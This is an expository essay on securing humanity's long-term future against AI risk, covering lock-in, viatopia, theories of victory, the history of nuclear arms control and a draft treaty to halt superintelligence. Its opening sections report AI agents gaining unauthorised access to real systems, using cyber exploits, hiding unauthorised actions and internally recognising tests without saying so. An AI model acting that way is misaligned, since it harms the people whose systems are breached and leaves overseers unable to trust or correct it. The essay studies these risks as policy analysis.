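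A more limited method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe this activity and another to reconstruct it from the description. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity represented a situation as a test, but its output did not mention this. This matters because a model that detects a test may behave differently when the danger is real. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to serve as a main safeguard.

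The need for AI systems that stay trustworthy through successive generations is growing, because a newer generation has become harder to check in one respect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less about its reasoning from what it writes.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

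AI agents have also misbehaved on real computer systems. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up unauthorized actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face.

Anthropic had similar problems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In a separate test by the British government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had switched off some safeguards. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

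Anthropic has used the training methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe on every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on their tests of misbehaviour. The models in these incidents had presumably received this training too, so success on one set of tests did not prevent later models from misbehaving in other situations. None of these incidents was an attempt to take over the world. The number of published cases also depends on how widely people use the agents and how much the companies disclose, so it does not show whether newer generations are less trustworthy.

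In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

### A faster succession

AI is also shortening the time between generations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

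Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, based on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Readers cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

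Researchers may be getting far more than twice as much done. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reasons that progress comes from both better methods and greater computing power, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

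The acceleration may continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Faster progress brings the risks closer together, even if it does not make each generation more dangerous. Fifty generations that each carry a 1 per cent risk would span fifty years if each took a year, but only twenty-five if each took six months. The risk per generation could also rise if safety research speeds up less than other AI research. This is plausible because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, whereas success in alignment research is hard even to define.

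Faster AI progress also leaves less time for outside scrutiny. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's models were advancing at twice their earlier pace, so they improved about as much during METR's eleven-week study as they previously would have in twenty-two weeks.

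## Keeping a secure order open to correction

Existential security needs an order that is very hard to overthrow but still possible to correct, because AI systems that stayed trustworthy through every generation could maintain a bad order as reliably as a good one. Suppose the great powers set up an authority to stop anyone from building dangerous AI and staffed it with such systems. It might keep existential risk low for a million years. But if its founders had written a moral mistake into its rules, such as denying all protection to digital minds that can suffer, the systems might enforce that mistake for just as long. If the mistake permanently deprived humanity of most of its potential, it would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, even if nobody ever broke the authority's laws.

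These two requirements conflict. In a February 2026 interview with MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Rob Wiblin said that easy lock-in would make it easier to protect an open-ended process but harder to prevent anyone from fixing an outcome. MacAskill agreed that the two goals are in tension.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people store detailed values without loss and build institutions that pursue those values faithfully. It claims that such an institution could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power backed it. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so its argument does not depend on superintelligence. It treats past failures,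 such as the collapse of Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, as weak evidence of what will be possible with AGI.

A stored mind could tell later generations what the founders would have thought about a case they never imagined, which a written law cannot do. This might be a human brain emulated on a computer, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Because the mind is digital, the institution can keep several copies and correct copying errors by majority vote. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at the next check, a majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With eleven copies, the figure is about once in two billion. This assumes that errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far apart to prevent a single meteorite or earthquake from damaging several at once.

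Storing an AI's original mind perfectly does not guarantee that the AI will act faithfully, because it has to learn as it works, and learning may change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original mind whenever a hard case comes up. The institution could brief several copies, giving each the arguments in a different order, and become suspicious if the order affected their verdicts. It could frequently reset the AI systems that do everyday work, and have less experienced copies supervise them. If some argument kept dividing the copies, the institution could train simple AI systems to recognise it and then shield everyone from it. An institution that was frightened enough of change could even halt all philosophy and technological development, which would reliably keep its values stable by preventing anyone from discovering that they are wrong.

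The founders would still have to solve an easier version of the alignment problem. They would need only human-level systems, whose values could differ slightly from their own. A dominant institution would also have no competitors to keep up with, so it could use very slow and expensive checks.

Agreement among the major powers matters because it would leave no outsider strong enough to intervene. Past regimes also fell because leaders died, new technologies favoured new values, or soldiers changed sides. AI systems need not age, and AI soldiers that share the institution's goals would have no reason to mutiny. The institution could also assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, eight chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so ten years later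 the same AI might cost between $300 and $15,000 a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would need nearly that much surveillance. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or rival powers, and from leaving for parts of space that it did not control.

They are less sure about faithfulness than about storage and defence. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by accepting complete stagnation. They think there is at least a 20 per cent chance that a trillion-year society is feasible, and that it is more likely than not if no alien civilisation interferes. Their main worry about defence is hacking, which might do more damage in a world with centralised power. They stress that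 their argument is about feasibility, and mostly leave aside whether anyone would want to do it.

More recent alignment research supports their caution about faithfulness. They expect testers who are as capable as the system under test to remove any clue that a situation is simulated, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Probably nobody today could build an institution that lasts a million years, but progress in alignment would make lock-in easier as well as making AI safer.

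### From ten years in power to permanent rule

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that events short of extinction can have lasting effects, contrary to the view that all such effects eventually fade. He uses the title for effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, that last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse. These effects can be reversible. For example, a ruler who could give up power at any time but never does would have the same effect as one who could not.

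MacAskill describes several ways this could happen besides AI-run institutions. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and none of them would have aged. People may also be able to choose the values of the next generation, whether biological or digital. A dictator who could do this would not need to spy on anyone, because the population would sincerely support the regime. A democracy might do the same with good intentions, by designing children and machines to share the moral views of its day. And if people could edit their own minds, a zealot might choose a faith that no evidence could change.

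Other developments would remove the shocks that have weakened rulers' hold on power in the past. Inventions would stop disrupting society once people had discovered nearly everything. Conquest would end if one power dominated the world, or if defence became so strong that everyone could keep what they had. Star systems may be easy to defend, so the groups that were most powerful when settlement began might keep their shares indefinitely. Settlement could begin soon after superintelligence. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output.

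A regime does not need all these technologies at the start. It might first make itself secure for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten of them, which would take it past 10,000 years. If the chance starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever, because a tyranny can meet the finite-sum condition just as a safe civilisation can.

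MacAskill personally estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so no order would last for ever. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt a locked-in order. But a bad order that lasted a billion years would still be close to permanent for complex life on Earth, because the planet is likely to support such life for only about that long.

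### Viatopia

Avoiding all lasting institutions would not keep the future open, because someone else might lock it in, or competition might lead to the unchosen future that Assadi describes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all changes except those made through a few processes people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill calls this approach "lock-out". He gave 80,000 Hours the example of the United States Constitution, which at its best protects free speech and lets later generations experiment.

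In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill names the broader goal. Viatopia is a waystation from which society is likely to go on to a "near-best" future, even if nobody yet knows what such a future would look like. In the interview, "near-best" meant at least 90 per cent as good as the best that people could achieve. The essay compares humanity to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know their destination but can still see the sense in climbing to higher ground. Its list of conditions, which MacAskill calls provisional, has two parts:

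- **Goods that help a society whatever it wants:** material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, gains from trade, and very low catastrophic risk.
- **Conditions for steering well:** a wide range of possible futures, people who are able and willing to reflect on their values, debates in which better arguments win, decision-making that helps people achieve what they value, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn all this.

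In Ord's sense, existential security also requires keeping the best futures within reach, so it is more than a single item on this list. Preserving *every* option would be self-defeating, because one option is to set up a permanent tyranny.

The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia. Utopianism, by contrast, means choosing an ideal society and aiming straight for it. MacAskill thinks it has a bad record, since most utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards now look dystopian. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill likes much of this, but doubts that it would help us set priorities when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. One reader asked when piecemeal engineering and viatopia would recommend different things, since piecemeal reformers also want peace and prosperity. Space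 settlement is a plausible example. It harms nobody today, so a piecemeal reformer might ignore it, while someone aiming for viatopia would worry about who gets the stars.

Wiblin asked whether viatopia was a vacuous idea, since it amounts to saying that people should get into a good position to reach a good future. MacAskill conceded that it is a framework for organising thought. It will give little guidance until somebody specifies how widely to spread power and who should make which decisions. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill favours spreading power widely, because any single ruler probably has mistaken moral views and is less likely to correct them without equals to push back. Charbel Raphael doubts that any one framework is enough, and would combine viatopia as a shared ideal with many local experiments and a budget for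 solving urgent problems one by one.

The reader who asked how viatopia differs from piecemeal reform also suggested that existing institutions might be enough. If there were several competing superintelligences, governments could tax harmful side effects, break up monopolies and redistribute income, and leave the rest to markets. But economic theory doesn't show that this would be enough. In ideal conditions, markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, but one person could still own nearly everything while eight billion live in misery. Markets can reach a fair outcome if governments first redistribute wealth in the right way, but then the fairness comes mostly from the redistribution, as the reader largely accepted. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about disempowerment raises a further problem, because a government that no longer needed its citizens might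 stop redistributing.

### Would a long reflection be free?

Hanson (2021) criticizes the long reflection more harshly in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*. Supporters have suggested that the reflection might last from centuries to millions of years. Hanson objects that people's many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely difficult to undo. Preventing all such changes for centuries, he argues, would take a far more intrusive world government than preventing nuclear war or pandemics would. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision, and the reflection might never end.

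Defenders reply that the ban need only cover changes that are irreversible even in principle. Critics doubt that anyone could draw this line, because with enough effort people could reverse almost anything except extinction. But the laws of physics make some other changes irreversible too. Because the universe is expanding, a spacecraft that leaves fast enough will eventually be beyond the reach of anything sent after it. A ban on such launches would not affect most of ordinary life.

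EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports a related objection, that eliminating nearly all existential risk would itself require irreversible decisions about global governance, space and human enhancement. The reflection is supposed to postpone those decisions. This is a serious problem for Ord's plan to reach security first and reflect afterwards, but less so if security can grow in stages. Finnveden and colleagues point out that founders could at first make an order stable for only a few decades, and settle more of its values as they became surer of them.

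People also might not reflect well. A society that had given up competition and material progress might lose some of the pressures that expose bad ideas. *The Long (Self-)Correction* questions whether people mainly lack time to think. It argues that humans are themselves unsafe, and so cannot safely build or oversee powerful AI. Another sceptic argues that anyone able to shield humanity from harmful influences but let helpful ones through would already understand human values well enough to skip most of the reflection. That seems too strong, since courts exclude some kinds of unreliable evidence without knowing who is guilty.

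### Smaller delays

Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and most of MacAskill's practical proposals are of this kind. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that the proposals are not deeply vetted and that many will probably turn out to be misguided.

One is to prevent autocracy, for example by training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and by buying military AI from several suppliers. Another is to slow AI's rapid self-improvement, perhaps by limiting how many chips or power stations countries build each year. MacAskill thinks most leaders would prefer this to an economy that doubled every six months, because they could easily lose power in such an economy. But each country would fear that its rival was secretly going faster.

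MacAskill would also postpone the division of space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that seized resources in the solar system could outgrow all the others without going to war. Restrictions could take effect only once the space economy reached, say, 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. MacAskill suggested to 80,000 Hours that nobody should settle other stars before 2100. Governments might agree to this more easily now, while few of them expect to go there soon. Waiting would probably sacrifice little of a future lasting billions of years, but somebody would have to stop those who refused to wait.

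MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. More recently, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements, which helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. Talks on definitive agreements began five years later, and these came into force four years after that.

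### A treaty with an expiry date

Giving a treaty an expiry date has drawbacks as well as benefits, as a simple model can illustrate. Suppose that states create an authority by treaty to enforce limits on dangerous AI. In every 20-year period, there is a 5 per cent chance that the authority goes bad, either because somebody captures it or because it begins to enforce a serious moral mistake. If the treaty never expires and a bad authority stays in place for ever, the chance of having one within a century is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

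Now suppose that the treaty lapses every 20 years unless its members renew it. The vote removes four out of five bad authorities. But members also fail to renew a good authority 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because each is holding out for better terms. Whenever an authority ends, there is a gap before states agree on a new one, and somebody may use it to build what the treaty had banned. If each gap carries a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, the total risk per term has three parts:

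- 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent, that a bad authority survives the vote and becomes permanent
- 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, that catastrophe follows the removal of a bad authority
- 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.95 per cent, that catastrophe follows the loss of a good one

The expiry date therefore cuts the risk of a permanent bad authority by 4 percentage points per term but adds about 1.75 points of risk from the gaps. All the assumptions are invented, and the table shows how the result changes when they change.

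| Treaty | Risk per 20-year term | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry date | 5% | 23% |
| Vote removes 80% of bad authorities; 20% risk in each gap | 2.75% | 13% |
| Vote removes 80%; 5% risk in each gap | 1.4% | 7% |
| Vote removes 10%; 20% risk in each gap | 5.6% | 25% |

States could make the gaps between treaties safer by keeping the old limits in force while they negotiate. Intelsat's definitive agreements took four years, so a treaty that expired before its replacement was agreed might leave a long and dangerous gap. But the extension would need a firm deadline too, or a bad authority could survive by dragging out the talks.

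In the last row, the expiry date does more harm than good because most bad authorities ignore the vote. An authority with obedient AI soldiers could do that, and 20 years might be long enough for it to reach lock-in escape velocity. The founders could try to prevent this by designing the soldiers to stop obeying the authority on the expiry date unless an independent body confirmed its renewal. This would use the methods that Finnveden and colleagues describe for a different purpose, fixing a procedure in place so that the outcome stays open. Every member would also need to check that nobody had tampered with the soldiers, which would take much better interpretability tools than exist today.

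Shorter terms give a bad authority less time to entrench itself, but they create more gaps between terms. Rapid AI progress could also make 20 years far too long, so Forethought suggests that a term could instead end after a set amount of computation. If the risk stayed at 1.4 per cent per term, even the best treaty in the table would have only about an even chance of lasting a thousand years. Existential security would therefore require each renewal to be safer than the one before.

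## Working back from the target: theories of victory

An expiry date can make a treaty safer, but it leaves open how rival states would come to sign one. Katzke and Bullock, writing for Convergence Analysis in 2024, argue that AI governance needs plans that cover the whole route, which they call *theories of victory*. The term comes from warfare, where it means the conditions for winning and a broad strategy for achieving them. For Katzke and Bullock, victory is an end state of lasting security from AI.

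Katzke and Bullock start from the end state because they think it is easier to work towards one outcome than to avoid many. They compare this to chess, where a beginner can either study each opening trap or learn one solid arrangement of pieces. Starting from the end state also shows when two policies conflict. For example, releasing powerful models for anyone to download might help people defend themselves, but it would make a halt to AI development much harder to enforce.

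### Testing a theory of victory

Katzke and Bullock require the end state to be secure, which they measure by its expected time to failure, and to keep humanity's options open. The strategy for reaching it must be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop immediately and voluntarily. It must also tell people what to do, so hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier will halt AI progress doesn't qualify.

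Some earlier success stories fail these tests. Convergence Analysis reviews several in a companion post on scenario planning, including six by Hobbhahn and colleagues. In one, alignment is much easier than expected, which the post calls more of a hope than a plan. In another, a serious AI accident leads to strict regulation. Nobody could responsibly cause such an accident, but governments could draft laws in advance in case one happened.

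Finally, the theory should work in every plausible scenario. It may therefore consist of several conditional plans, such as one for a world where alignment is easy and another for a world where it is hard. This is the most demanding criterion because the number of scenarios grows quickly. Three possible dates for advanced AI and three levels of alignment difficulty make nine scenarios. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertainties with a total of 47 possible values, which yield more than 15 million combinations.

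Kilian and colleagues used expert forecasts to reduce these to four. But the companion post recommends scenario planning because expert forecasts about AI are unreliable. Nobody can show that a theory of victory works in every plausible scenario, so a more realistic test is whether it still works under the few uncertainties that would most change the choice of plan.

### From tracking chips to a secure world

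Tracking AI chips is a present-day policy that could form part of such a plan. In an essay for *Time* that Convergence Analysis quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called for governments to track every such chip sold, as part of a worldwide moratorium. The chain from this policy to a secure world might run as follows:

1. Chip makers report every sale, and inspectors can find the chips afterwards.
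2. Governments therefore know who has enough chips to train a model above an agreed limit.
3. They notice when somebody begins to train one.
4. They stop the training before it finishes.
5. Every country expects this to work, so none sees a reason to race in secret.
6. The limit holds until people know how to build more capable systems safely.

If each step has a 90 per cent chance of working, given that the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain has a 53 per cent chance. At 80 per cent per step, it has a 26 per cent chance.

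The first step could fail because of chips sold before the register began, or because a country outside the scheme makes its own. The second and third become harder as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and that this number halves every year. After ten years, fewer than 100 chips would be enough, and inspectors would be looking for a room instead of a data centre. Yudkowsky proposes to keep lowering the limit, but then the rules would cover more and more ordinary computing.

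The fourth step may require force. Yudkowsky would be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, which would be extremely dangerous if the data centre belonged to a nuclear power. The fifth step depends on trust between states that each fear the other will gain a decisive advantage.

The multiplication is too pessimistic in one way, because the steps can have substitutes. A whistleblower might report a secret project that the chip register had missed. A chain that breaks after ten years might still have given other work enough time to succeed. Even so, writing out the steps shows that a register achieves little by itself. Somebody also needs the authority to act on what it reveals, and a reason to expect the time gained to be useful.

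### Bohr, Russell and Einstein

People have tried to plan backwards from a secure world before. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the wartime allies to discuss international control of nuclear weapons before anybody used one. In *Bohr Letter to UN*, Bohr (1950) quoted his July 1944 memorandum, where he had warned that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. His eventual aim was an "open world", in which every country could see what the others were building.

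Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. Bohr's 1944 memorandum did not explain how inspections would work or what would happen to existing weapons. According to CERN Courier, Churchill angrily rejected Bohr's proposal. In September, Churchill and Roosevelt signed an agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), that ruled out telling the world about the atomic bomb project and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

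The philosopher Bertrand Russell began writing about the bomb three days after Hiroshima was destroyed. *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945) proposed an international authority that would control all uranium and have the sole power to make nuclear weapons. Russell feared this was "Utopian", because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up its arms. The alternative was for the United States to use its temporary superiority to disarm every country outside a close American alliance. Russell thought any wars this required would be brief, but doubted Washington would do it.

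David Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell wanted to threaten war to prevent it, not to start one. The distinction is real, but such a threat works only if the other side believes it. In October 1945 Russell wrote that if the Soviet Union still refused to join after time for reflection, a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find".

Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he thought frightening the Soviet Union would make war more likely. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), he proposed inviting the Soviets to join and, if they refused, starting without them. They could stay out without penalty, send observers to every session and join later. The new organisation would keep no military secrets. Einstein saw "great peril" in this plan too, including the risk of civil war if a member tried to leave.

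Russell and Einstein agreed on the end state but not on how to reach it. *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (Blitz, 2000) recounts their argument by letter that November. Einstein warned that Russell's latest article would increase the danger of a preventive war. Russell replied that the only hope for peace, and a slender one, lay in "frightening Russia".

### Why international control failed

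Within a year of Hiroshima, something close to Russell's Utopian authority had become official American policy. In March 1946 a group of American experts proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's nuclear material and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants across several countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from this period that proposals usually seen as naive can gain serious support, so a strategy's plausibility can change quickly.

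The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. It removed the great powers' veto over nuclear matters and promised swift punishment for violators. It also required a survey of Soviet resources first, while the United States gave up little until later. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring states to destroy all nuclear weapons within three months of the treaty coming into force. Only the United States had any at the time. The Soviet proposal also kept the veto.

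Both plans would have left no state owning nuclear weapons, but each required the other side to take the first serious risk. In the final vote that December, ten countries voted in favour. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

A fairer order of steps might not have saved the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for their failure, including deep mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946 the Americans had given up hope of an agreement and were negotiating only for propaganda, and the Soviets had similar motives. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, ending the monopoly on which Russell's strategy depended. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

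Russell kept his goal but changed his strategy. In the 1950s, once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, he hoped that neutral countries would mediate between them, and he later turned to mass protest. A theory of victory with conditional plans would work in roughly this way, although Russell made his later plans only after the earlier ones had failed.

### Why deterrence does not count as security

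No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, perhaps largely because of deterrence. But this record is too short to show that the danger is low. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since the first Soviet test, the chance of avoiding it so far would still have been about 46 per cent.

Convergence Analysis does not count deterrence as security, because deterrence relies on leaders behaving rationally.

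### Where AI differs

Katzke and Bullock identify several differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Some make a secure end state harder to reach, while others could help.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on the route to security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own nuclear material | Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it | A single theft could defeat years of control |
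| Civilian value | Weapons have a single, destructive use | The same system can be useful in almost any work | Stopping costs countries and companies much more |
| Loss of control | A bomb has no goals of its own | A superintelligence might turn on its makers | A race is less attractive to anyone who believes this |
| Defensive use | A bomb can only deter another bomb | AI can help to block attacks | A world with many AI powers might be made safe |

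Atomic energy and AI differ less in civilian value than they seem to. In the 1940s many people expected great benefits from atomic energy, and Zaidi and Dafoe explain that this is why the planners did not simply propose to ban it. The planners had to separate its dangerous uses from its peaceful ones, as a treaty on AI would. That would be harder with AI, which is already used throughout the economy and is developed mostly by private companies.

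The danger of losing control of AI could give rivals a shared reason to stop, which nuclear weapons never did, but only if their leaders take the danger seriously. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe note that accident risks from AI are more subtle and depend more on theory.

Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that could make an AI race harder to end. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. But there is no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop giving a country an advantage.

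### Should planners aim at an end state at all?

Convergence Analysis argues that a lasting existential risk has to become negligible, or it will end in catastrophe. This is a reply to the many people who think of risk management as a process that never ends, which would make it a mistake to look for an end state. But the work need not stop once the risk is negligible. Inspectors could stay on duty forever while the yearly risk kept falling, as the companion post recommends.

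Another worry is that nobody has been through a transition to superintelligence, whereas military planners can study centuries of failed campaigns. As an example of what can go wrong, Blitz cites Russell, who opposed war with Germany in 1936 partly because he expected modern weapons to devastate cities within days. Russell later admitted that he had overestimated the effects of bombing. The nuclear case supplies some relevant experience, but Zaidi and Dafoe caution that it is, to some extent, a single observation.

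Our inexperience with superintelligence is a good reason to distrust any detailed plan, but it affects every policy on superintelligence, including doing nothing. Bohr foresaw a nuclear arms race a year before the first nuclear test, despite similar inexperience. He was much vaguer about the remedy, and current theories of victory may well have the same weakness.

Even a good plan might have nobody to carry it out. Zaidi and Dafoe found that policymakers in the 1940s mostly muddled through, with short-term aims and poor information. A theory of victory could still help such people if it showed them which of today's options would rule out a secure future.

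In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that governments should build *resilience*, which means making shocks less likely to cause harm and limiting the damage when they do. They favour this approach because they see no sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe and do not expect experts to agree on an estimate. Their examples of resilience measures include early warning systems, whistleblower protection and better defences against known threats. They reject *nonproliferation*, or restricting powerful AI to a few actors, because it creates a single point of failure. If somebody leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one, a society that relied on restrictions will be unprepared.

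In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and they think the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available. They argue that if restrictions can gain only a few months, the priority should be preparing for what follows.

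This is a serious objection to the chip-tracking chain, but a few months are worth more when AI is improving quickly, especially if defenders can use the new models first. Resilience also has a limit, because humanity can't recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because a system would have to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone gave it real power. The incidents of 2026, in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, make this argument less reassuring.

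There is much less disagreement about particular policies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, since defences must not fall behind attacks. The Institute for Law & AI recommends "radical optionality", in which governments avoid overregulation for now but rapidly build the institutions and legal powers to respond to many possible futures. Most of these measures would fit almost any theory of victory.

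The conflict is sharpest over openly released models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour them as a way to spread defensive tools and prevent monopoly, but accept that they could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. Governments could reverse a subsidy or a licensing rule, but they could not recall a model that thousands of people had already copied.

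## Stopping short of superintelligence by agreement

Some researchers want governments to prevent the most dangerous AI models from being built, so that none has to be recalled later. They propose a *moratorium*, an enforced international halt on AI development beyond a set limit. The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can build it safely. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not exist.

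### How a halt would work

The treaty starts with a limit on training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. Of two models released in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure that governments could revise.

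Governments could enforce such a limit because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Members would track every new chip and search for existing ones, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Registering only new chips would be easier, but the danger depends on the number of chips that remain hidden, not their share of the world's total. Voluntary declarations would not be enough either, because China and the United States would each suspect the other of hiding some chips.

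Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, they would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a secret illegal run would be very slow. But a hundred clusters of this size could finish the same run in about a week if they could work together efficiently over the internet, and inspectors looking for large data centres might miss them.

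Inspectors would also have to check what the known chips were doing, because the treaty allows people to run existing models. At first they would need continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might later do some of this checking, which would allow a wider range of safe uses with fewer visits.

A cap on computing power would not be enough if algorithms kept improving, so the treaty also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, which would make interviews and whistleblower programmes practical. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so a new algorithm in one would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

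Penalties would begin with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could take stronger measures, largely unspecified in the main text, to disrupt a project. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues think enforcement has to be global because a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

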